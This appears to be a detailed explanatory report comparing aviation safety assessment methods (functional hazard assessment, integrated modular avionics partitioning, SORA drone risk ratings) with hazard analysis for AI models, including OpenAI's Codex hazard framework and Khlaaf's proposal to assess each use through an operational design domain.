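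Safety work outside the constituent continues much as before. System engineers set requirements for the constituent, as they would for a valve or a computer. Its developers follow a separate process for collecting data, training the model and verifying the result. They then implement the model in ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards. Finally, they check that the installed version still performs like the trained one, because they usually train on powerful computers with tools that don't suit an aircraft.

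The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples labeled with the right answers. Training must happen offline, so the weights stay fixed once the aircraft is in service. Information security and human factors are out of scope.

Developers still need an FHA. If it puts the constituent above DAL C, they cannot use the standard, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The FHA requirement matters more for frontier models than the DAL C limit does, because without a severity class nobody can tell whether the standard applies.

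The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and holding a second ballot in March. By June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, gave the end of the year as the planned date. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, so the text is not final as of early December and the limits could still change. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

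Publishing the draft may not resolve the FAA's concerns. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model rather than how well the finished model performs. A careful process can still produce a poor network, and nobody can check a finished network for mistakes by reading its code.

### How a network gets its failure probability

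The draft standard needs a level for each constituent, and designers get it from the functions above. Durand and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway. Their FHA is notional, and all its limits are per approach:

| Function | What goes wrong | Severity class and DAL | Allowed probability per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide vehicle attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic, A | 10⁻⁹ |
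| Provide vehicle location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous, B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Provide vehicle heading | Loss of heading | Catastrophic, A | 10⁻⁹ |
| Determine height above ground | Loss of the estimate | Hazardous, B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Provide runway detection | Runway not detected | Major, C | 10⁻⁴ |

Only runway detection uses machine learning. It is numbered 112.345 in the full table, under function 112, vehicle location. Detecting the runway is one way the aircraft determines where it is.

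A fault tree connects the two limits. Suppose a missed runway leads to a wrong latitude only if a second, independent navigation source also fails on the same approach, and the probability of that failure is 10⁻³. The network may then miss the runway with probability 10⁻⁴, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. If the second source used the same camera, glare could make both fail at once and the multiplication would no longer be valid. The network's looser limit therefore depends on the two sources being independent by design. EASA does not allow a reduction in level simply because a network is part of a larger system.

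(The figure of 10⁻⁴ is rather generous. With one approach in a five-hour flight, it works out at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, about twice the FAA's limit for a major condition.)

The designers now have a required level of rigour and a numerical target. Durand and colleagues prefer to treat the network like a piece of hardware and test the finished item without looking inside it. They argue that there are too many architectures to certify one by one, and that allowing only networks people can interpret would give up performance that could make flying safer. A separate team keeps a set of test images that the developers never see, so that good results can't come from memorising the answers.

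To turn test results into a failure probability, the engineers need to know how often each condition will occur in service. In this method, the ODD lists the conditions, such as weather, time of day and runway type, with their expected proportions. The engineers multiply the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of approaches, then add the results to get the overall probability.

For example, suppose a network misses 2 runways in 100,000 by day and 50 in 100,000 by night. If one approach in ten is at night, the overall probability of a miss is 0.9 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target. If an operator flies half its approaches at night, the probability rises to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and the same network fails the target, because its actual use no longer matches the declared use.

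Demonstrating a lower miss rate also takes many more tests. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10⁻⁴, a team needs about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss. For 10⁻⁷, it needs about 30 million. Durand and colleagues therefore use a statistical method that concentrates simulated tests on the most informative conditions, but the numbers of approaches required help explain why regulators are starting with the lower levels.

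The notional table lists "runway not detected" but not "runway detected in the wrong place", which a real assessment would have to include. The second failure could be worse if the aircraft steers towards the wrong place. Durand and colleagues also limit the damage from bad outputs by not letting the network operate the controls and by using conventional systems to bound and monitor its output. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* examines a related technique called run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a system during operation and can switch to a safer alternative. That 2026 report still concludes that safety-critical systems need significant advances in assurance and certification.

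### EASA's position on general-purpose models

The FAA is learning from individual applications, while EASA is writing a general framework first. In its guidance so far, EASA initially accepts only networks that developers train offline by supervised learning, and only below levels A and B. It also wants explanations that suit the audience, so that engineers can investigate a fault and pilots can judge a recommendation. This goes further than the black-box approach of Durand and colleagues, because EASA considers a failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

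The first applications are narrow. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun alerts as the likely first use and traffic detection as the next.

EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover systems that assist people or work with them, and leave generative AI to a later extension. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

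EASA's draft guidance goes further than its current rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper, which is guidance and not law, that adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human present. An online essay, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft also covers large language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots. Developers may use ready-made ones, subject to strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of performance. But the draft covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific jobs in defined contexts, and says that no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence.

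These positions fit together if "narrow" describes the whole system's job, not everything the model inside it can do. A language model can write poetry, but an airline might install one only to suggest why a pump has failed. At an EASA-hosted event, the Lufthansa Group described its investigation of such a troubleshooting assistant. EASA's September paper suggests that regulators ask applicants what high-level task a system supports, what the limits of its operational domain are, and what people should not use it for. An airline can answer these questions about a troubleshooting assistant, even if the model's developer could not answer them about the model itself.

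### Opaque or open-ended

Regulators don't put it in these terms, but aviation has begun to accept opaque components on condition that their function is fixed. A component is opaque if people cannot follow how it produces its output. Recommended Cruise Level is opaque, but its function can be stated in one sentence. A spreadsheet program is open-ended, meaning that nobody can list in advance what it is for. Its programmers can read every line of its code, but they cannot list what people will calculate with it or what harm a wrong total will do. A frontier model is open-ended in the same way, and it is also opaque.

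The remedies for opacity in the aviation work all depend on the network having a known function. Engineers can measure how often a network misses a runway because they know it is meant to find runways. They can choose a suitable backup for the same reason, and set bounds for a monitor because they know what a sensible output looks like.

Understanding a network better would not give it a defined function. If researchers could explain every weight in a frontier model, they might discover abilities nobody intended, which would be very useful to a safety analyst. But they still would not know who would use the model, for what, or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

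The two problems are not fully separate, because opacity makes it harder to find out what else a system can do. This affects the troubleshooting assistant more than the altitude adviser. Tracing code to requirements used to show that software contained nothing extra. Tracing can't provide this evidence for a neural network, but Recommended Cruise Level hardly needs it, since its network can only produce an altitude. A language model produces text, which could contain an invented repair procedure or an answer to a question unrelated to aircraft.

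A designer could let the assistant choose only from the aircraft's approved procedures. At worst, it would then choose the wrong one or none, and an analyst could classify those failures without understanding the model. If the assistant can write any text, the airline has declared a function for it but not confined it to that function.

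## Shared avionics computers and multi-role drones, which have no single fixed function

An airline can give a language model a job that the model's developer never thought of. Aviation already has equipment with no single fixed function. Aircraft makers install general-purpose computers whose suppliers may not know which programs will run on them, and a drone operator may use the same drone to survey a field and deliver a parcel. Engineers assess the functions of the programs that run on the computers, and operators of many drones assess each kind of flight. Regulators don't try to list everything the equipment could be used for.

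### A computer with no aircraft function

Older airliners have a separate computer for each job, such as controlling the brakes or measuring the fuel. Engineers call this a federated architecture. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), programs for several jobs, called hosted applications, share a platform of processors, memory and an operating system.

The main guidance on shared avionics computers is DO-297, which the American standards body RTCA published in November 2005. The FAA's draft advisory circular AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, accepts DO-297 with some additions and is meant to replace a 2013 version. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) offers one optional way to show that these systems are safe.

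DO-297 defines an aircraft function as a capability that the hardware and software of the aircraft's systems provide. A component, such as a processor module, "does not provide an aircraft function by itself". An analyst doing an FHA on a bare platform therefore couldn't determine how severe its failures would be. For example, the severity of "programs stop running" could be anything from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", depending on the programs.

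The analyst has to start with the functions the platform hosts. Each function, such as braking, gets the same FHA it would get if it had its own computer. Engineers then work out what the platform has to do to keep each failure condition within its limit. The FAA leaves DO-297's own safety assessment process outside the scope of its circular and lists ARP4761 among the documents to use with the circular.

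Sharing a platform also creates failures that separate assessments would miss. The S18's requirements limit uneven braking combined with a loss of steering to about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Suppose separate computers control braking and steering, and each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of causing the relevant failure in an hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of both in the same hour is 10⁻⁸, which is within the limit. If the two functions instead share one platform, and it has a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing in a way that disables both, the combined failure is a thousand times more frequent than the limit allows.

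The engineers could then require a much more reliable platform, or put steering on a second one. Either way, the hazard of a function leads to a requirement on a computer. The same applies to development rigour. If braking needs level A, the operating system that protects it from the other programs presumably does too, since a mistake in the operating system could cause the same accident.

A supplier often wants to build the platform before anyone has chosen the functions. The FAA points out that a strict reading of DO-297 would forbid this, because engineers would have to validate each level of requirements before moving down to the next. The agency also accepts a bottom-up approach, in which the supplier designs for assumed uses and documents the rules that users have to follow. Later, the company putting the system together checks that its applications follow those rules and that the platform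 meets the requirements that come from the real functions.

### Partitioning and declared limits of use

The FAA wants functions on a shared platform to be as isolated from one another as they would be in separate boxes. The main technique is partitioning. The operating system typically gives each application its own area of memory and its own slices of processor time. If the fuel program gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own time, and the braking program still runs on schedule. Robust partitioning has to hold in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors.

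Good partitioning greatly reduces testing. DO-297 calls a system composable if adding an application does not invalidate any requirement already verified for the others. Engineers can then test each application on the platform separately, without repeating every test whenever the set of applications changes.

The supplier also declares a usage domain, a complete list of the conditions, such as configuration settings and usage rules, under which the platform performs as documented. Application suppliers show that their own programs stay within this domain, and the integrator shows that all the programs together do. Companies can divide the work differently, but they need to agree on who does what. An FAA handbook on these systems is partly meant to inform the parties of their commitments to each other.

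A platform supplier can get FAA authorisation for the platform alone, but this does not establish that the platform suits a particular aircraft. The company applying for installation approval remains responsible for showing that it does. That company has to disable any platform functions it doesn't use, or otherwise make sure they cannot interfere with the ones it does. When someone finds a fault in the platform, engineers have to consider every aircraft function that uses the affected part.

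### Whether anyone can partition a model

The FAA's draft covers aircraft computers, not language models, so comparing the two is an extrapolation. They seem fairly similar at first, because a frontier model's developer also supplies a general product that other companies use to build specific ones. Engineers can use ordinary partitioning on the computers that run the model, so that one customer's session cannot read another's files, and can run a coding agent's commands in an isolated environment.

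They can't do the same inside the network. A coding product and a medical product built on one model use the same weights, and nobody knows how to reserve some of the weights for coding and isolate the rest. A flaw in the weights can therefore affect every product, like the platform failure that disabled both braking and steering. A company that wants only a coding assistant also can't switch off the model's knowledge of chemistry the way an integrator switches off an unused function. It can block chemistry requests or train the model to refuse them, but it would struggle to prove that the ability is gone.

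Composability holds when a company builds a new product by writing new instructions for the model, because the weights stay the same and the other products are unaffected. If the developer instead trains the model further to improve that product, composability fails, because the weights change for every product that uses the model and earlier test results may no longer apply.

Even with perfect partitioning, a language model would differ from an avionics platform in a more basic way. The platform executes instructions that somebody else wrote, and correct execution means the same thing for brakes as for fuel gauges, so its supplier can test for it without knowing what the instructions are for. The builder of a product that uses a language model may write only a page of instructions and leave the model to work out the rest. Whether the model does so correctly depends on what the product is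 for, which the model's developer may not know.

A developer could still declare limits of use. AI companies already publish usage policies, but these mostly set out what customers are allowed to do. A usage domain comes with a commitment that the platform will perform as documented for anyone who stays inside it, and no developer can currently promise that about a frontier model's answers. The arrangement also relies on a competent integrator whom a regulator can hold responsible. For a model, the integrator might be a bank with a large engineering department or one person writing an app at home. (European law also separates models from the systems that companies build with them.)

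The bottom-up approach looks more useful. A developer training a model for agentic coding could treat coding as an assumed use, assess its hazards, and publish the assumptions and test results. A company building a coding product could then compare them with its own requirements. This would cover only the uses the developer had assumed, but platform suppliers work under the same restriction.

### Drones whose functions depend on the mission

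The integrator of a shared avionics computer decides what it will do before the aircraft carries passengers, but a drone's job can change from one flight to the next. In a NASA paper on the gaps in FHA for new kinds of aircraft, Mbaye and colleagues give the example of firefighters, who might use a drone at a wildfire for surveillance or to deliver supplies. These missions involve different flight profiles, roles and ways of coordinating with other aircraft, so the functions at the top of the FHA can differ from aircraft to aircraft. A delivery drone's FHA would include "release the load at the right place", but the FHA for a drone that only carries a camera would not.

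The severity of a failure also varies with location. With nobody on board, the main danger of losing the aircraft is that it might hit a person or another aircraft, which is a bigger concern over a city than over open country. In an ordinary FHA, analysts judge such differences qualitatively. Mbaye and colleagues think this may be inadequate for aircraft designed for a controlled environment, because leaving that environment can change the severity considerably.

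Automation adds rows to the table. Flying into a storm has traditionally counted as human error and been addressed through pilot qualification, but if the drone is supposed to detect storms itself, missing one becomes a design problem. The NASA researchers also want analysts to consider hazards that arise from disturbances and interactions when nothing has failed.

ARP4761A gives little guidance on identifying functions. This matters more for such aircraft than for airliners, because the list of functions can depend on which expert writes it. The researchers contrast the standard with another SAE document, numbered 926, which explains in much more detail how to draw a system's functions as a block diagram before looking for failures.

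The choice of function matters even for brakes. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues (2025) class an unannounced loss of the function "decelerate aircraft on the ground" as catastrophic in a sample row from their slides on *Towards Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, whereas the S18's limit for losing all wheel braking implies only "hazardous". Both could be right, because an airliner without wheel brakes can still slow down with reverse thrust and spoilers. But an analyst who confused the two functions would set a limit a hundred times too strict or too loose.

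Mbaye and colleagues propose to support the experts with computers. Software would search incident reports for hazards that people might overlook, analysts would describe the functions in a formal modelling language, and simulations would then test failures under many conditions. When the mission changed, the team could update the model and run it again. This could make it much easier to grade the severity of the same failure over a city and over a forest. They acknowledge, however, that such simulations take significant effort to set up and still reflect the analyst's assumptions. Someone also has to specify what the drone is for before the simulation can start.

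### Rating the operation instead of the aircraft

Drone regulators already have a method that mostly avoids this question, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS). The current edition, 2.5, is *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (JARUS, 2024). *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (EASA, 2025) introduced it into the EU's guidance in September 2025. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), said it would accept only this edition for new authorisations from 31 March 2026.

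SORA covers the "specific" category of drone operations, which lies between low-risk "open" flights and "certified" ones that need an approach more like the one used for airliners. The operator carries out the assessment, but the drone's maker may supply evidence. The targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and fewer than one collision with crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, or per billion where air traffic services keep aircraft apart.

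SORA needs no list of functions because it reduces every failure to one event, which JARUS calls loss of control of the operation. It covers a drone that crashes, leaves its planned airspace, or departs from its route and stops responding to its pilot. The event is the same whether the drone was filming or making a delivery, and whether its battery or its software failed. The only harm SORA considers is the death of uninvolved people, on the ground or in other aircraft.

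Two operators want to use the same model of drone, which has a wingspan of 3 metres and a top speed of 35 metres per second. One wants to survey farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and the other wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with just under 5,000. Each operator first looks up a ground risk class in a table. The drone's size and speed determine the column, and the population density of the most crowded part of the area determines the row. The farmland flight is class 4 and the suburban flight is class 6, because each tenfold increase in density adds one to the class.

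Next comes an air risk class from a to d, which describes how often the drone would typically encounter crewed aircraft. Suppose both flights are in class b, where an encounter is unlikely but not negligible. The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL then sets the robustness required for 17 safety objectives, of which three appear here:

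| | Farmland survey | Suburban delivery |
|---|---|---|
| People per km², at most | Under 50 | Under 5,000 |
| Ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | b |
| SAIL | III | V |
| Crew trained and current | Medium | High |
| Drone designed for system safety and reliability | Low | High |
| Essential parts designed to an airworthiness standard | Not required | Medium |

A measure is rated on how much it reduces risk and on how good the evidence for it is, and the lower rating is its robustness. In general, the applicant only has to declare compliance at the low level, has to supply evidence at the medium level, and needs a competent third party to verify compliance at the high level. In the EU's edition, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), a SAIL III operator can meet the objective on bad weather by using a drone whose designer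 has issued a statement of compliance. A SAIL V operator should use one with a type certificate, the kind of design approval that airliners have.

A company that has to show a high level of system safety will probably still need something close to an FHA, but whether it needs one depends on where the drone will fly.

Operators can also reduce the ground risk class. A parachute that softens the impact can lower it by one point at medium robustness. Showing that most people below are indoors, and that the drone could not get through the roof, can lower it by another. With both, the suburban delivery would drop to class 4 and SAIL III. Promising to fly slowly does not change the initial class, because JARUS uses the highest speed the drone can be commanded to fly.

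Some operators can skip most of this work. Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS updates predefined risk assessments and BASIC operations manual* describes three ready-made assessments for drones of up to 3 metres, 35 metres per second and 25 kilograms, flying over areas with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. The farmland survey might qualify for one if it also met the conditions on airspace and how the drone is flown.

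### Leaving the planned area

A drone that is out of control may leave the farmland, so the operator must also assess the surrounding area. JARUS sets the extent of this area as the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, which here is 6.3 kilometres (35 m/s × 180 s). Operations with a low SAIL need stronger containment, because their operators have provided less assurance that the drone will stay under control. For a 3-metre drone that could not penetrate a building, with an outdoor crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 people within a kilometre, the required robustness of containment is high at SAIL II, medium at SAIL III and low at SAIL IV.

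These requirements depend on an estimate that drone operators dispute. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper by Dutch operators, sets out the assumptions for low-robustness containment. The drone is assumed to leave its permitted volume with probability 10⁻³, and the system for ending the flight to fail with probability 10⁻¹, so the probability of a fly-away (prolonged uncontrolled flight) is 10⁻⁴. According to Unmanned Airspace, the operators put the actual figure at around one in a million flight hours, and data from the manufacturer DJI supported them. The operators and DJI both have a commercial interest in looser rules. Fly-aways are easy to recognise and count, so more flight records could probably settle the dispute.

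Operators can also use flight records to get a wider authorisation. In the EASA edition, a drone's designer can support an application with 300 hours of failure-free representative tests at SAIL II, or 3,000 hours at SAIL III. Completing 3,000 such hours gives 95% confidence that the drone loses control less than about once per 1,000 hours. That limit is a thousand times higher than the target rate for deaths. The method therefore relies on fewer than one loss of control in a thousand killing somebody, and most of the safety at this level comes from flying where there are few people.

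In EASA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the operator might be allowed to fly over areas with up to 5,000, under otherwise identical conditions. The operator would have to show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or that any new ones are under control. EASA doesn't consider this kind of testing feasible at SAIL IV or above.

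### Size and speed for an AI model

JARUS wrote SORA for drones, so applying it to AI models is again an extrapolation, but its approach of rating the operation carries over quite well. Suppose two companies use the same model to repair software. At one, the model works on a copy of the code with no network access, and a programmer reviews each change. At the other, it can alter the live system that a hospital uses to schedule surgery. The second use clearly deserves a higher class, just as the suburban flight does. The model's permissions would correspond to the planned airspace, the number of people who depend on the software to population density, and the isolated environment to containment.

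Size and speed are much harder to match. They are useful because they limit the damage. A 3-metre drone flying at 35 metres per second can hit only a limited number of people in one crash. Using the drone's top speed instead of its planned speed also makes sense, because the drone may be out of control. The closest equivalent for a model is probably a measure of the most it can do, such as the longest software task it can finish unaided, perhaps combined with how many actions it can take in an hour. These measures would help to compare models, but neither limits the harm a model could do, since deleting a database can take one short command. The number of parameters is as easy to measure as a wingspan, but it is even less closely related to what could go wrong.

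SORA can use such simple measures because a drone kills bystanders in essentially one way, by hitting something. JARUS excludes most other harms from the method, including loss of privacy, financial loss and damage to critical infrastructure, which would be among the main concerns for a model that writes software. It also excludes dangerous cargo such as explosives, which needs a separate approval, much as intrinsic hazards need their own examination in an airliner. Like an FHA, SORA would not cover deliberate misuse, because a model that obeys a malicious user has not gone out of control.

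SORA also requires an operator who can say where the drone will fly. A hospital that installs a coding agent could describe its use in similar detail, and a regulator could check the description. A developer that offers a general chatbot to the public is also the operator, and would have to describe uses that include almost anything people might ask for. If the developer publishes the weights, it can recommend limits on use but has few ways to enforce them.

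## OpenAI's Codex and a hazard analysis that began with capabilities

When OpenAI released Codex in 2021, it had to assess the model without knowing what people would do with it. Codex was a language model that wrote code, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. Codex had a narrower use than a general chatbot, but its code could end up in anything from a school exercise to a medical device.

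*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex and summarised its hazards. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin et al., 2022) then set out the hazard analysis method. Both teams did the work at OpenAI, so the developer was assessing its own product.

### Why the team tested the model first

An aircraft maker can start its FHA before it has a design because its engineers already know a lot about brakes. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that traditional risk assessments rely on this kind of background knowledge, which gives analysts a fair idea of what a system will be able to do, where its limits are and how it is likely to fail. In 2021 nobody fully understood these things about models that write code, so the team evaluated capabilities before assessing risks, an order they admit may seem counter-intuitive.

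One drawback of starting with capabilities is that the team needed a trained model to test. The results could influence how OpenAI released Codex, but they came too late to influence the decision to train it.

OpenAI already had a benchmark, HumanEval, with 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes a function in words and includes tests that the code has to pass. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general language model it was based on, solved none. But that score doesn't help an analyst decide whether the model could write part of a weapons system.

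Khlaaf and colleagues therefore looked at what makes a request difficult. One factor is how abstract it is. "Return the larger of two numbers" almost fully specifies the code, but "build a booking system for a clinic" leaves the programmer to divide the work into parts and make them fit together. The other is how much the program has to keep track of, such as variables that depend on one another or several processes running at once.

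Codex did fairly well with two or three variables but did poorly when four or more interacted, even if the request was short. In one example, Chen and colleagues asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of x, y, z and w. Codex changed x and y correctly but did not change w, and then multiplied only z by w. It also failed every test that required several processes to share data safely. It worked best on single functions or modules and could not handle a high-level specification such as the requirements for an aircraft.

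Chen and colleagues measured part of this decline more precisely, using requests that chained together simple steps such as converting text to lowercase or deleting every third character. Each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, so four extra steps would cut it by a factor of roughly 16 to 81.

The rest of the evaluation depended heavily on expert judgement. Whether Codex answered correctly often depended on a single word in the request, so the team could not be certain what the model could do. These limits no longer apply, since today's coding agents make changes across whole projects.

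### A military severity scale, adapted for text

Khlaaf and colleagues adapted their hazard analysis from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). Contractors who follow the standard identify hazards partly from a system's intended use and operating environment. It includes a functional hazard analysis as an optional task that a contract may require. Khlaaf and colleagues chose something closer to a preliminary system hazard analysis, which let them cover a wide range of hazard sources. They listed six: applications, alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what the user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Their table therefore starts with a source of hazards, whereas an aircraft maker's would start with a function.

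They also rewrote the severity categories, because a model can harm people through what it writes:

| Category | Department of Defense | Khlaaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
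| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; or reversible significant environmental damage |
| 3, marginal (OpenAI: major) | Injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000 | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people, or reversible moderate environmental damage |
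| 4, negligible (OpenAI: minor) | Injury that costs no working days, minimal environmental damage, or a smaller loss | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

The new terms come from a list of four losses: direct harm, incitement (which includes manipulation and radicalisation), discriminatory harm and consequential error. A consequential error is a mistake in judgement caused by the model that makes someone's life worse, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count.

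The definition of direct harm is too broad for the severity table, which puts direct harm in the same category as death. The definition includes emotional injury, such as that caused by abusive text, so an analyst who followed the table literally would rate a cruel message as catastrophic.

Khlaaf and colleagues also went beyond the standard by including in their analysis people who set out to do harm. The Department of Defense defines a mishap in terms of unintentional death, injury or damage, and the FAA similarly leaves out sabotage.

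As in the standard, each hazard gets a rating that combines its severity number with a letter for its probability: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) or improbable (E). The rating determines what happens next:

| Decision | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and fix immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: senior management decides | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
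| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The Department of Defense warns that an assessment of software "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because nobody can estimate a program's failure rate from historical data as they would for hardware. It tells engineers to combine severity with how much control the software has, from programs that only inform an operator to programs that act before anyone can intervene. Khlaaf and colleagues did not adopt this method. This probably mattered little for Codex, since a programmer could reject any suggestion, but it would matter much more for an agent that runs commands itself.

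### Three hazards from source to rating

One hazard in the published table is that Codex might help a hostile state or group build a weapons or aerospace system. This could happen if Codex were given a high-level description of the system and successfully wrote some of the code. The team rated this hazard 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. They proposed limiting how many requests a user could make and restricting the generation of helper functions, and rated the hazard 3E with these controls.

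The second rating is odd because the team lowered the severity and left the probability unchanged, although limiting requests should make such a project less likely to succeed. They don't explain why a weapon built with a slower assistant would do less damage. The change doesn't affect the decision, since 1E and 3E are both acceptable with management review. The original 1E depended on the capability results, so if a later model made the hazard occasional instead of improbable, the rating would become 1C, which is unacceptable.

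Another hazard is that Codex might respond to buggy code with more bugs. Chen and colleagues tested this by showing the model three worked examples before each of 158 problems. When the examples contained subtle mistakes, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little. This gap grew with model size, so the team could not assume that a more capable successor would be safer. The hazard table rates this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable. With code-scanning tools, further training and clear documentation, the rating falls to 2C, which senior management may accept or reject.

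The third hazard, biased code, has the same two ratings. When Chen and colleagues asked for a function that classifies people by race, many completions offered only a few categories, often "White", "other" and one or two more. A programmer who accepted one without much thought could build those categories into a product that affects many people. The proposed controls included usage policies, blocking some completions and choosing training data more carefully.

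Nobody had measured how much any of these controls helped. Khlaaf and colleagues call the size of the reductions an open question, so the second rating in each pair is a forecast.

In an FHA, analysts use the list of functions to decide where to look for failures. The Codex team instead used its capability results mainly to estimate how probable each hazard was. The team judged severity from its own ideas about what people might build with the code, which a capability test can't supply.

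### What the API made possible

The team analysed Codex as a service offered through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a request to OpenAI and gets code back, but the customer never has a copy of the model. OpenAI can therefore see the requests, limit their number, block some answers and cut off customers who break the rules.

Some of the proposed controls would have limited Codex to coding tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues worried that people would use it as an ordinary language model, so they suggested checking for answers that contained no code, which might mean that someone was using it for conversation. This check is similar to the monitors that aircraft designers put around a neural network, but it is a weaker barrier because a harmful answer can also contain code.

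A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these controls, so the lower ratings apply only to Codex served through an API. A company that released the same model for download would have to rate it again.

### Models trained for code and models that happen to write it

Khlaaf and colleagues analyzed only models that developers had trained specifically to generate code. They excluded models that can write code only because a large, varied training set included a little code, though they note that there is "not a hard and fast distinction" between the two.

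Test results from 2021 already showed how much general models and code models overlapped in ability. GPT-J, a general model whose training data contained about 8% code from GitHub, solved around 11% of the HumanEval problems. A Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters solved 13%. An analyst looking only at the models' capabilities would have had little reason to assess one and ignore the other.

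Codex also kept some general abilities. OpenAI built it by training GPT models further on code, which made training faster but did not improve the final results. When Chen and colleagues prompted Codex to write comments about religious groups, it reproduced biases similar to GPT-3's. They thought its text probably did less harm on average than GPT-3's, because people mostly gave Codex precise, neutral requests, but that the worst case was likely to be similar.

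The distinction therefore mostly reflects what the developers were trying to achieve. It helps in deciding which hazards to examine first, but much less in deciding which ones to leave out.

### Khlaaf's case for assessing each use

Khlaaf, one of the framework's two primary authors, criticised it the following year in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf writes that it was unclear how to carry out the assessment across many applications, especially for general models such as GPT-3 and Claude. The hazard sources were also too general to lead analysts to hazards systematically. An analyst who starts with "applications", for example, still has to think of every application.

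She thinks better lists alone would not solve this. Most assessments of AI examine a system's general properties without defining the conditions in which it will operate. For a general model, she argues, this makes evaluating risk "intractable", because the model has too many applications and each brings its own risks.

Her solution is the operational design domain, which Collins also defined for its altitude network. She takes it from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI systems with five categories, and shows how to use them with a program that looks for skin cancer in images:

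| Category | What it covers | Entry for the skin cancer program |
|---|---|---|
| Application domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, from the people who label data to the people the model makes judgements about | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system where the harm arises, such as the interface or the training data | Training data |
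| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and race | Race |
| Assets | Things an organisation could lose, such as data or money | Data |

The training images don't represent every skin tone, so the program may miss cancers in patients who are not white. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B.

Assessors first choose the application and the part of the system to examine. They then go through all the categories and consider how the entries could combine to cause harm. A developer that wants to offer a general model in many domains needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same flaw can have different consequences.

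This is more systematic than six broad sources, but it is still a lot of work. Even at the top level, her other four categories contain 8, 6, 19 and 7 entries, which gives 6,384 combinations for a single application domain. An assessor could dismiss most of them at a glance. The categories also don't set limits. A driving system's domain, by contrast, might exclude snow, which engineers can check for. "Human health" gives an assessor a topic to consider, but someone still has to write down which patients, images and decisions the system is for.

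Khlaaf supports her demand by comparing AI models to aircraft. Regulators certify a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no standard approach for a "generic" vehicle across all domains. She concludes that it would be unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate general models for every conceivable task.

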